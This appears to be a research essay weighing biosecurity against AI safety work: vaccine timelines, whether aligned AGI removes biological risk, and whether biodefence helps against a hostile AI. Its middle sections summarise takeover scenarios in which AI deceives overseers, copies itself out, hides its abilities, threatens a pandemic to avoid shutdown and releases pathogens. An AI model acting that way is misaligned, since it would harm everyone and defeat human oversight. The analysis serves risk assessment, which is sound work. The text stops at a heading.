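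Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and US emergency authorization, so an AI that produced the design instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Moderna could work so fast because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI design would help far more against a pathogen as difficult as HIV.

Researchers spend much of an early trial waiting to see whether volunteers fall ill. *A novel and safe SmartCap® SC101 to develop the COVID-19 mRNA vaccine* describes a trial of a different vaccine in 30 people. Three volunteers got the low dose at least a day apart, and the researchers watched them for a week before injecting the other 12 in that group. After another week and a safety review, they repeated the process with a higher dose. Each person's second injection came 28 days after the first.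 Even with instant paperwork and analysis, at least 53 days would pass between the trial's first injection and its last.

Large trials also involve waiting. Moderna gave its two Covid-19 vaccine doses 28 days apart and began counting infections for its main result two weeks after the second, so no volunteer could contribute to that result until six weeks after the first dose. The researchers then had to wait until enough people had caught the virus. Deliberately infecting volunteers would be quicker, but whether to allow that is an ethical decision that more intelligence doesn't settle.

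Amodei says that the COVID-19 vaccines won approval in nine months, about the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation, and that two months would arguably have been enough. With Moderna's trial design, two months would leave less than three weeks for everything besides the six-week wait. Regulators would have to let the stages of testing overlap or accept weaker evidence. They could write rules for that before AGI arrives.

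Some delays are purely procedural. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a key US meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. That requirement would still have applied even if an AI had reviewed the data in a minute.

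Drugs usually take longer than the COVID-19 vaccines did. According to *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025), the final stage of testing often costs more than $500 million and lasts several years. Amodei blames much of this cost and delay on drugs that barely work, because small benefits are hard to measure. Detecting a benefit one tenth as large generally takes about 100 times as many patients. If AI designed drugs that worked very well, trials could be much smaller and faster. But better drugs would not make rare side effects easier to find. A trial of 30,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, which matters for a vaccine that a government wants to give to everyone.

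The surest way to avoid these delays is to finish the trials before the outbreak. In June 2026, the University of Cambridge announced the first human trial of a vaccine whose active ingredient was designed entirely by computer. Scientists used AI to find features shared by a group of coronaviruses, including bat viruses that have not yet infected people. The vaccine appeared safe in 39 volunteers and produced immune responses to several of the viruses.

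A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would be very useful. In 2026, existing Ebola vaccines did not work against the strain behind an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. But in Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026), the immunologist Neil Mabbott calls the immune responses in the Cambridge trial modest and thinks a universal vaccine is still a few years away. Nobody knows whether the trial vaccine prevents infection or how long any protection lasts. An attacker could also choose a pathogen from a family the vaccine doesn't cover.

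Once regulators approve a vaccine, manufacturers have to make enough of it. AI can help to plan factories and find faults, but building the factories and filling billions of vials takes time. *Quantifying AI-to-Clinical Translation* (2025) forecasts that the time needed to make a personalised cancer vaccine will fall from 8–12 weeks to under four, but only over the next 5–7 years. Each of those vaccines is made for one patient, so the forecast is little help in estimating how long it would take to make doses for a whole country.

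Half the world's population had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine only by about November 2021, almost a year after the first approvals. Martin-Orozco, Vale and colleagues (2023) developed a cheaper vaccine, PTX-COVID19-B, because poor countries had little access to the existing ones. Robots could eventually take over much of the production and delivery, but building them would also take time.

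People also have to accept the vaccine. About a fifth of Americans never had a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One commenter on the "worse before better" post thinks the country is less prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, because people trust health authorities less and governments have cut their budgets. A persuasive AI might convince some people who would otherwise refuse a vaccine. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that when AI can argue well for anything, people may become more suspicious of all arguments, including good ones.

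In his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports work on vaccines, masks and clean air, but warns that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited". Pathogens spread on their own, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment, and they rarely do so fast enough. He thinks technology could eventually shift the balance towards defence, but that until then people will have to rely mainly on preventing attacks.

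### Worse before better

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI will increase the danger until AI is powerful enough to remove it. Models can refuse dangerous requests, but people find ways around the refusals, and even if one company solved that problem, a competitor probably wouldn't. The paper's main argument would hold even if every model refused every such request. On this view, nobody today understands biology well enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI that speeds up biology in general will give people that understanding, because scientists can't advance the field without learning what an attacker would need to know.

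The post concludes that AI can remove the risk only by taking control of what people do with biology. As long as people do science for themselves, some of them could misuse it. A government could use AI to stop them, but only by watching everyone so closely that people would lose much of their freedom. The danger would last from when AI starts to speed up biology until an AI, or a government with one, has that control. A shorter interim period would lower the biological risk, but it would also leave less time to align AI and so raise the risk of an AI takeover.

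The post goes too far in claiming that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant, because any ability to make an extinction-level pathogen is worse than none. The risk also depends on how many people the pathogen could reach. If ten years of rapid progress put clean air in most buildings and good masks in most homes, more people might be able to make a dangerous pathogen, yet each attack might kill far fewer people.

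The post is also about eliminating the risk, but a donor can be satisfied with reducing it. Police and intelligence services already stop some attacks without controlling all of science, and checks on synthetic DNA sales are far less restrictive than a ban on independent research. An aligned AI could improve both. Some risk would probably remain if people kept their freedom, which counts against both the post's demand for total control and the hope that AGI would end biological threats.

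One commenter disputes the starting point, arguing that some states have probably been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but have never wanted to. On this view, AI would increase the danger mainly by extending that ability to small groups. Another commenter replies that some groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to end the world. AI raises the risk either way, but if the first commenter is right about states, more of that risk already exists.

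A shorter interim period lowers the risk of deliberate attacks more clearly than the risk of accidents. Accidents may depend more on how many dangerous experiments people run than on how many years pass, so a shorter period with the same number of experiments might have almost as many accidents.

The trade-off with takeover risk also affects how long a donor should expect the interim period to last. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Fast progress leaves an interim period of one year and a 50% chance that AGI is aligned, while slow progress leaves eight years and a 90% chance. The average interim period is 4.5 years, but it rises to 5.5 years if AGI is aligned, because an aligned AGI is more likely to have come from slow progress. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever slower progress makes alignment more likely. People who would leave biosecurity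 to an aligned AGI should therefore expect to wait longer for it than their overall forecast suggests.

### How well the replies hold up

One reply in the comments accepts much of the argument but says there are choices besides whether to speed AI up. Developers and governments could steer AI towards defence by collecting the right data, training models for monitoring, and using them to spot preparations for an attack. The commenter expects this to hold off the threat for a long time, though probably not permanently, and suggests limiting the danger of mass surveillance by building systems that can only watch for biological threats. This is the strongest of the replies, but it is also an argument for biosecurity work, since someone has to collect the data and build the systems.

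Another commenter points to computer security, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos can help both attackers and defenders by finding hidden weaknesses in software. If defenders get the model even slightly earlier, they can fix every weakness it can find before attackers start looking. The commenter sees no reason why careful releases could not work as well for other dangers.

The reply is weaker in biology because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within a day, but nobody can protect people's lungs or buildings that quickly. A few months of early access would help scientists design a vaccine but would not give them time to test it and vaccinate everyone. A third commenter, who is otherwise hostile to the post, agrees that defenders have an advantage in computer security that nobody has shown they have in biology. The reply does hold for biosecurity tools that are themselves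 software. For example, before releasing a model, a company could let the makers of DNA-screening programs use it to find sequences that their programs miss.

Another objection is that the post assumes AI will speed up biological research but not its management. Some management could become faster. Ethics approval takes 50–138 days on average, and when Hebenstreit and colleagues asked researchers about it, four of the seven who answered thought a 100-fold speed-up was plausible. AI could also read every research proposal and flag the dangerous ones. But people still have to agree on laws and treaties, and reviewers see only the work that scientists submit. The objection therefore weakens the argument about accidents in ordinary laboratories more than the argument about secret attacks.

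### What people can leave to aligned superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, argue that problems besides alignment need work now, because superintelligence won't necessarily settle them all, for better or worse. They accept that some work should wait. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today helps only until then.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe several conditions under which waiting is a mistake. A problem may arise before AI can deal with it. People may be setting lasting rules today. Some work takes years however clever the planners are. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the advantage. Work done now may also let AI help sooner, improve the help it gives, or widen access to that help. They write about many problems besides pandemics, and the table applies their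 conditions to three kinds of biosecurity work.

| Condition | Stockpiles of masks | Detection networks | Vaccine research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem arises early | Yes; attacks may come before AGI | Yes, especially for silent outbreaks | Yes, but only vaccines that finish trials in time will help |
| People are setting lasting rules | Hardly | Yes, on privacy and access to data | Yes, on emergency trials and approval |
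| The work takes years | Yes, for production and delivery | Yes, for sites, staff and past readings | Yes for trials and factories; less so for design |
| Agreement is easier before anyone knows who gains | Yes, on sharing masks | Yes, on reporting outbreaks promptly | Yes, on sharing doses |
| Work now brings AI help forward | Hardly | Yes; AI needs data to learn from | Yes, through trial data and automated laboratories |
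| Work now improves AI help | Hardly | Yes, by limiting it to pathogens | Yes, if it serves vaccine scientists but not attackers |
| Work now widens access to AI help | Masks work without it | Yes, if poor countries can use the analysis | Yes, if they also have factories |

Mask stockpiles meet fewer of the conditions than the other two, but they meet the two that matter most if AGI arrives soon. People may need masks before then, and AI can't speed up mask production much. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend stockpiling protective equipment, installing germicidal ultraviolet light and building systems to track new pathogens, all as soon as possible.

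Detection networks meet every condition to some degree. Recognising an unusual sample requires records of what is normal, and a future AI cannot collect wastewater samples from 2027 after the fact. Agreements are also easier to make early. A country that reports an outbreak may face travel bans, so governments are more likely to promise prompt reporting, and compensation for countries that report, before anyone knows where the next outbreak will start.

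The slow search for new vaccine designs can wait for later AI, as can the search for drugs by hand. Work on spare factories, volunteers who have already agreed to join a trial, and rules for emergency approval needs to start before then, because it would make any later design useful sooner. A donor who expects AGI soon could therefore favour this work over the search for designs, except where a vaccine has a good chance of being ready before AGI.

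The condition about lasting rules also covers mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Scientists may need decades to make one, but there are two reasons not to postpone a defence against them. Researchers can more easily agree not to build them while no laboratory has invested much in the attempt, and Amodei warns that AI could shorten the wait.

### Who controls an aligned AGI

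An aligned AI does what its makers and users intend, and some users intend harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines that companies have solved the problem of AI going out of control and that anyone can rent a genius-level AI that obeys them. People with the skill to cause a pandemic usually have good careers and little wish to kill strangers, but such an AI could give that skill to people who do want to kill strangers, most of whom now lack it.

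Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would use this help to attack. An attack would take months of patient work and might infect the attacker, and it would not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible. But with millions of users over several years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack. If he is right, the yearly risk of an attack might rise after AGI arrives, even though the AI is aligned.

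A company that rents out its AI can refuse dangerous requests, but a competitor could save money by not filtering them. Anthropic's filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models. If anyone can copy the AI itself, users can remove the filters. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like many people to have access to superintelligent advice without access to dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons, but that is much harder to arrange once copies circulate freely.

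If only one company or country has AGI, fewer attackers can use it, but fewer people may get its protection. Suppose AGI protects two billion people and leaves the other six billion as exposed as before. For a donor who counts every life equally, three quarters of the need for older defences would remain. The protected people might also face new variants that evolved elsewhere.

Unequal access to AGI could also make states more willing to use biological weapons. A state would have less fear of infecting its own people if its AGI could design a vaccine and the government could vaccinate them in advance. A mass vaccination campaign would be hard to hide, but a government could disguise its purpose. Other countries would then need defences that did not depend on the same AI, so masks, air filters and their own vaccine factories would be more useful to them after AGI than before.

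## Whether biodefence helps against a hostile AI

States hesitate to release contagious weapons that might infect their own people, but a misaligned AI would lack that deterrent because pathogens can't infect software. According to step 3 of the argument against biosecurity, such an AI would kill or disempower people whatever biodefences they had. If that is wrong, masks and clean air would help against a hostile AI as well as against terrorists, states and natural outbreaks.

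### Why an AI might turn to biology

Pathogens kill people but leave power stations, factories and data centres standing, so they would suit an AI that wanted to keep that infrastructure. The AI might not need to release a pathogen. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Snyder-Beattie, Wiblin pointed out that an AI that could threaten to kill everyone could bargain from a strong position against being shut down.

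An AI might find it hard to make a threat of biological attack credible. Snyder-Beattie notes that a state can test a nuclear weapon but can't easily find out how a biological one would behave once released, and an AI would have the same problem. But people with no defences might give in even to a bluff, because ignoring the threat would risk everyone's lives.

A bigger obstacle for the AI is that it runs on hardware that people maintain. If it killed nearly everyone too early, the power would fail and it would stop running. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told 80,000 Hours that it would first need an industrial base of its own, run by robots or by people it had recruited or enslaved. Snyder-Beattie cites another of Greenblatt's suggestions, that an AI might risk crippling humanity and then rebuild from what remained, with further attacks on the survivors.

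### What the published scenarios assume

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an American company's misaligned AI deceives its overseers and designs a successor that is loyal to it. By December 2027, the successor could plausibly seize power by force, but people might still switch it off, so it relies on ordinary politics instead. It becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, gains control of weapons and factories, and strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese rival. The AI that replaces both systems does not release biological weapons until mid-2030, when robots can do all the work. The weapons kill almost everyone, and drones kill the survivors.

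By then, people have gone two and a half years without a realistic chance of regaining control. Masks might have saved some of them from the pathogens but not from the drones.

According to SuperSummary's study guide, biology has an earlier role in the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself from the company that made it and runs secretly on 2,000 chips, while other copies work for businesses around the world. It is not yet superintelligent, because it can't redesign itself without risking a change in its goals. It also fears rival AIs, some in military laboratories that it can't reach.

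Sable therefore starts a pandemic. The first symptoms resemble a cold, but a fatal illness follows, and people depend on Sable's copies to design a treatment for each patient. This lets Sable choose whom to save, and people devote every available chip to running it. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots begin to replace the missing workers. Sable needs people until it becomes superintelligent, about three years after it leaves the laboratory.

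The story gives Sable long-term memory, reasoning that people can't read and a single mind that improves as it runs on more chips. To avoid attention, it hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. For the pandemic, Sable builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine and follows orders. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video version whose AI is more like today's, reasoning in words and running as many separate copies. The video's makers think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario.

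Yudkowsky and Soares write in the Resources for Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the story "isn't a prediction", and that many other paths lead to the same end. Greenblatt describes five such paths. A vastly superhuman AI could invent weapons nobody else has, or perhaps manipulate people into acting against their own interests. An AI of roughly human ability, whose copies worked fast and cooperated well, could build up its own industry and then kill most people with a pandemic. It could also turn robot armies against the governments that built them, with or without biological weapons. Greenblatt thinks the most plausible path may be that the AI behaves well until people have handed over everything it needs.

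Only one of the five paths depends on biology, but it is among those that demand the least ability.

### What a defence could achieve

Snyder-Beattie argues that being able to withstand an outbreak could make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems. This is deterrence by denial, with an AI as the attacker. For example, suppose an AI values control of the world at 100 and a failed attack, after which people shut it down, at zero. If waiting for a better opportunity is worth 60, the AI will attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. A defence that cuts that chance from 80% to 40% would deter it.

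The same defence would not deter an AI for which waiting was worth only 20, though it would still halve the AI's chance of success. Greenblatt says an AI might be in a hurry because rival AIs might overtake it, people might organise a response, or it might be impatient. An AI that expects its makers to replace it with a model that has different goals also has little to gain by waiting.

If a hostile AI gave up on causing a pandemic, most of its alternatives would be slower and harder to hide. Building a robot workforce, for example, takes longer than starting an outbreak. Greenblatt hopes to force misaligned AIs to either act too early or keep doing useful work for people. If one acted too early, people could catch it, study what went wrong and use the evidence to persuade others of the danger.

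Delaying a hostile AI helps only if its chance of success falls in the meantime. That chance would fall if people improved their oversight, but it would rise if they kept giving AI control of factories and weapons. People may also fail to stop a buildup they can see. In the scenario AI 2027, the robot armies are built openly, and the US and Chinese governments each welcome their own because the other is building one too.

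If the AI attacked anyway, biodefence could keep enough people healthy to fight back. A thousand survivors might be able to rebuild after an ordinary pandemic, but an AI that was still active might hunt them down first. Defeating it would take engineers, soldiers and officials who could find its computers and shut them down. Masks for essential workers would therefore help more than a few remote shelters.

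Physical barriers also don't require people to outthink the attacker. Huie quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who advises designers to assume that their adversary is smarter, has better resources and technology, and has already studied their defences. Esvelt's answer is to keep pathogens physically away from people, for example with equipment that surrounds the wearer with clean air at slightly raised pressure.

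### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the fullest case that defences could work even against very advanced AI. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

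Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. Each case of a disease like measles infects about 15 others. An 18-fold cut would lower that to 0.8, and the disease would die out. But Buterin's range for the combined effect is 10- to 20-fold, and after a 10-fold cut each case would still infect 1.5 others and the outbreak would grow. An engineered pathogen might also spread more easily than measles, or go undetected by the tests.

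Buterin accepts that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. His measures don't cover mirror bacteria or tiny killer drones, though he doubts that either could give an AI a sudden and complete victory. He claims that even a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose.

For biodefence to work against a hostile AI, local authorities must be in charge of physical security, and the AI must not control them. The AI must also be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking, or to dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. Buterin thinks security could end up under local control or not, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He is more hopeful about hacking, because developers could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it. To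 counter manipulation, he wants people to have loyal AI assistants that run on their own devices.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly AI with enough preparation could defeat any particular plan, including a biological one, but doubts such an AI would exist in time. A friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would probably lose, and he expects the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back more than three months. In the comments, Tom Davidson replied that six months may not matter much if the physical side of a takeover takes years.

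Abram Demski pointed out that in AI 2027, all the best AIs are on the same side, and people rely on them to develop the defences. The AIs could fail to invent a defence that would block their takeover, or supply a poor version of it. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of ideas, because a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo thought people would never agree on which omissions were suspicious. Lukas Finnveden expected such checks to have a substantial effect if the whole company insisted on them, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation.

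Demski's objection applies mainly to defences that people have yet to build. A hostile AI in 2029 can't spoil the design of a mask that a factory moulded in 2027, though it might disrupt the supply of new filters. Wastewater sequencing and DNA screening are more exposed, because both depend on software that needs updates. The possibility of a hostile AI is therefore a reason to build simple physical defences before people hand design and production to AI.

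Kokotajlo also concedes that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, perhaps more like a war than a single biological strike. He agrees that defences like Buterin's could prevent an instant, total defeat, but not that they could win the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to robot armies built in America and China.

### An attacker with other options

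Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that even an enormous effort to secure DNA laboratories and the internet "almost surely wouldn't work" against a superintelligence. It might pay a laboratory abroad, use robots to build its own, or start a cult. They think it would most likely find a way that nobody today can foresee, and they conclude that the realistic time to stop it is before anyone creates it.

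Biodefence could help more in their own story, because Sable starts the pandemic before it is superintelligent and while it still needs people. It uses the pandemic to gain computing power and overcome resistance to automation. Masks would probably not have stopped the outbreak, since nobody would have worn one for what seemed to be a cold. Early detection of the virus or continuous air treatment might have stopped the plan from working. But Sable was also sabotaging rival companies and promoting robotics, so it might still have won without the pandemic, though more slowly.

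The value of a biological defence against a hostile AI depends on the AI's next-best plan. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of success with a pandemic and a 50% chance with its next-best plan. A perfect defence would lower the AI's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If the next-best plan had a 69% chance, the same defence would lower the AI's chance by only 1 point.

### Three levels of ability

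A weak rogue system might be an escaped model that runs on stolen or rented computers and is about as useful in a laboratory as today's AI. It would have to hire people to do the physical work or trick them into doing it. Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and concluded that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. The trial in which AI did little to help beginners complete laboratory work also suggests that such a system would struggle unless it recruited experts.

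DNA screening could stop a weak AI system from getting the materials it needs. Suppliers would have to confirm that a real laboratory had placed the order, because AI agents have already got past software safeguards by hiding that they were AI. If a pathogen got out, masks and detection would help as much as they would against a human attacker. A system this weak would have little chance of taking over, so the benefit would mostly be lives saved in an outbreak.

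Biodefence could make the most difference against an AI about as capable as a state weapons programme. Such an AI could do the work of thousands of scientists, and screening might only slow it down, because it could operate through a front company or a laboratory it controlled. But a biological attack might be its only quick way to overpower people, especially before anyone had built large robot armies. If masks and clean air kept society running, the failed attack would expose the AI while people could still shut it down.

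Biodefences would have to last longer against a hostile AI than against most human attackers. Snyder-Beattie's four pillars plan assumes that someone stops the attacker after the first release, but an AI could keep attacking until people had found every copy of it. It could also switch pathogens between attacks, which favours masks over vaccines.

This stage could also be very short. In AI 2027, only nine months pass between an AI that can replace the best programmers and a superintelligence. Nobody could build a national mask stockpile in that time, so it would have to be ready beforehand.

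A hostile superintelligence would probably have weapons other than biological ones, so biodefence would matter only if something else limited its options. For example, an aligned AI of similar ability might be fighting back, and masks would give the aligned AI more time. A superintelligence without robots might also still need human workers, and a protected population would be harder to threaten. But if the superintelligence already ran the armies and factories, masks would not change who was in control.

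The table applies these arguments to each kind of defence.

| Defence | Weak rogue system | As able as a state programme | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and customer screening | Could stop it | Slows it | Hardly matters |
| Respirators | Save lives if prevention fails | Matter most, by keeping essential workers alive | Help only if it still needs people or faces an aligned rival |
| Clean indoor air | Saves lives if prevention fails | Matters most, especially if it runs before anyone detects an outbreak | Helps in the same cases as respirators |
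| Wastewater detection | Gives useful warning | Helps if the AI can't alter the results | Helps only if people have an AI they can trust to check the results |
| New vaccines and drugs | Help if there is time | Help less, because the AI can switch pathogens | Help only if an aligned AI designs them |

### How much takeover risk depends on biology

Common estimates of biological risk mostly leave out attacks by a hostile AI. Ajeya Cotra thinks Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% estimate probably covers people who use AI to make worse pathogens and release them deliberately or accidentally, but not misaligned AIs that use pathogens to take over. Biodefence might also prevent some of those takeover attempts, in which case the estimate undercounts the harm biodefence could avert. Cotra doesn't think the undercount is huge, because biology is only one path to takeover. *How I think about catastrophic biological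 risk part II*, a forum post that breaks the risk down by source, also excludes AI as an actor from its figures.

There is no good estimate of the share of takeover risk that involves biology. Another forum post, *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right*, makes a rough guess using forecasts from the site Metaculus. The forecast shares for each cause of a global catastrophe added up to 132%, perhaps because some catastrophes would have more than one cause. Biology's share was 27%, and the post guesses that AI would also be a cause in about half of those cases, or roughly 15% of all catastrophes. The writer admits knowing very little about the subject. The guess also doesn't separate AI takeovers from attacks by people who use AI.

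Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders it asked named a killer pathogen as their greatest fear, but they were mainly worried that a person would use AI to make one. It also cites a study in which 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both estimates cover more than biological risks.

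A useful estimate of biology's share of AI takeover risk should separate takeovers that need a biological attack from those that merely include one. AI 2027 ends with a biological attack, but the AI has already won by then, so a perfect biodefence would not have prevented the takeover. Biology's share should be larger if AI is decades away from inventing new kinds of weapon, because a hostile AI would have fewer alternatives, and smaller if people are likely to hand over power willingly.

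Suppose that the risk of an AI takeover is 10%, that a fifth of that risk depends on biological attacks, and that a defence stops half of those attacks. If the AI still takes over by other means in half of the cases where the defence works, the defence lowers the takeover risk by 0.5 percentage points. Halving a 1% risk of an ordinary biological catastrophe would give the same reduction. But if only a twentieth of the takeover risk depends on biological attacks, and the AI takes over by other means nine times out of ten, the reduction is 0.025 points. The evidence doesn't rule out either set of assumptions, so a donor can count protection against a hostile AI as a possible bonus of masks and clean air, but not as the main reason to fund them.

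## Choosing between biosecurity and AI work

Most people who worry about both AI and engineered pandemics think AI is the greater threat to human survival. They can still believe that the next person should go into biosecurity, because what one more person achieves depends on how large the risk is, how far it can be reduced, and how many people already work on it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares problems on these three factors, which it calls scale, solvability and neglectedness.

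### The case for moving people into biosecurity

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra argued that a number of generalists in effective altruism should probably switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Generalists here are people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. Cotra put existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, and so accepts that AI matters much more. But far fewer people work on biosecurity, and much of the work is straightforward. Cotra thinks straightforward work is harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

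Cotra recommended the switch most strongly to people who can't tell whether their AI work does any good, and to people with a background in engineering or the physical sciences. It might also be a good choice for someone who likes technical problems with quick feedback but isn't suited to machine learning research.

Snyder-Beattie had made a similar case two months earlier, telling 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the worst biological catastrophes. The mask project had about three full-time staff and the early detection project 10 to 12. Nobody worked full-time on distributing glycol vapour or on improvised air filters. Snyder-Beattie says effective altruists tend to crowd into the same work. Candidates for these biosecurity jobs often ask who would take the post if they turned it down, and Snyder-Beattie says there is often no one else.

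Wiblin replied that technical AI safety now has clearer projects than it used to. Snyder-Beattie agreed that it had probably become more tractable over ten years, but admitted to not following the field closely. Snyder-Beattie answered "possibly" when asked whether a wish to recruit people might be influencing the advice.

Tyler John reached much the same conclusion in a forum post. John expects people to get round the safeguards on AI models and the controls on biological materials, which leaves biodefence as the approach most likely to work. According to John, the field has a plan and money but lacks entrepreneurial people who can run a large project on their own. AI work has more need of skills in machine learning, communication and diplomacy. John recommended only that the next three to five entrepreneurial people who are undecided between the two fields choose biosecurity.

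John thought that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon was knowledge rather than manual skill. That premise looks weaker now, because AI did little to help beginners complete the work in the laboratory trial. The argument about staffing doesn't depend on that premise.

Abbey Chaver, in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, also judges that biosecurity is probably neglected relative to AI safety at the margin. Chaver and Snyder-Beattie both work at Coefficient Giving, where Cotra used to work with Snyder-Beattie. Cotra says that biosecurity is "definitely not my lane" and relies partly on Snyder-Beattie's view of how large the risk is. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

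### How many people would have to work on AI?

A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Assume logarithmic returns, as Ord did. The value of one more person is then proportional to:

risk × share removed by each doubling ÷ people already in the field

Suppose, for illustration, that the existential risk is 2% from biology and 25% from AI, that 100 people work on biosecurity, and that doubling the number of people in either field removes the same share of that field's risk. One more person then does equal good in either field when 2 ÷ 100 equals 25 ÷ the number of people working on AI, which happens at 1,250 people. If more than 1,250 people work on AI, the next person does more good in biosecurity.

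Recent counts suggest that more people than that work in biosecurity. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, a 2026 forum post, cites an estimate by Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving that about 160 people work full-time on existential risk from biology. Perhaps fewer than 30 of them work on the four pillars. With 160 people in biosecurity, the break-even point rises to 2,000 people in AI.

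In 2025, organisations focused on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. AI is still the better choice if that total is right and both fields are equally tractable, because one more person does about 1.8 times as much good there as in biosecurity. But the total leaves out many university researchers and Chinese groups, and people at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. The number of technical staff had also been growing by about 21% a year. If the true total is now above 2,000, biosecurity is the better choice.

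The calculation so far does not account for the chance that AGI makes biosecurity work obsolete. Clatterbuck and Moran (2025), in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, argue against writing off whole fields because of AI. One commenter replied that even if AI doesn't make other work useless, it might reduce that work's value by 50–90%, which could justify moving a lot of money and people. The table applies reductions of 50% and 90%. Its last column assumes 160 people in biosecurity and 1,100 in AI.

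| Value that biosecurity work keeps | Break-even number in AI, with 100 people in biosecurity | Break-even number in AI, with 160 people in biosecurity | How many times as tractable biosecurity must be to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,250 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Half | 2,500 | 4,000 | 3.6 |
| One tenth | 12,500 | 20,000 | 18 |

These cuts may count the effect of AGI twice. Cotra says the 1–3% estimate already takes short timelines into account, so it would already exclude any risk that an aligned AGI would remove. A project still loses value if it isn't ready in time, so the right cut depends on its lead time. The middle row might suit a mask stockpile that misses half of the dangerous period, and the bottom row a drug programme that misses nearly all of it.

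Clatterbuck and Moran replied to the commenter that AI can also make other work more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients of biological weapons achieves little while most would-be attackers don't know how to make such weapons, but much more if AI gives them that knowledge.

### Is biosecurity easier to make progress on?

With today's headcounts, the case for biosecurity depends on it being more tractable than AI safety. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan would at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes. Suppose another 160 people could cut that risk from 2% to 1%. To achieve as much per person, another 1,100 people in AI would have to lower the 25% risk by about 6.9 percentage points, or more than a quarter. If obsolescence halves the benefit of the biosecurity work, the people in AI would have to lower their risk by only 3.4 points.

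Nobody has measured either effect. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a 2026 forum post, cites an estimate that fairly tractable measures could remove almost 95% of existential risk from biology, which is much more than Snyder-Beattie's team claims.

Work on mirror bacteria is the best example of a few people apparently making a large difference. Snyder-Beattie used to put the chance that these bacteria would cause human extinction at 1–2%. After scientists who had wanted to build them largely agreed not to, Snyder-Beattie lowered the estimate to perhaps 0.25%. If those guesses are right, a small group removed at least 0.75 percentage points of existential risk, largely through discussion. But keeping the agreement in force as the underlying technology improves could be harder than reaching it.

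A modest advantage in tractability would justify moving only a few people into biosecurity. On the same illustrative figures, with 1,260 people across both fields and no cut for obsolescence, the best split would put 174 people in biosecurity if work there were twice as tractable, only 14 more than today. If it were three times as tractable, the best number would be 244, which would mean moving 84 people. John's advice to the next three to five people is therefore easier to defend than a general call to leave AI safety.

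The risk estimates matter as much as tractability. Under Cotra's ranges, AI could be about seven to 30 times as dangerous as biology. With 160 people in biosecurity, the break-even point would then be about 1,070 to 4,800 people in AI. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply that AI is only three times as dangerous, which would put the break-even point at 480.

### What the comparison leaves out

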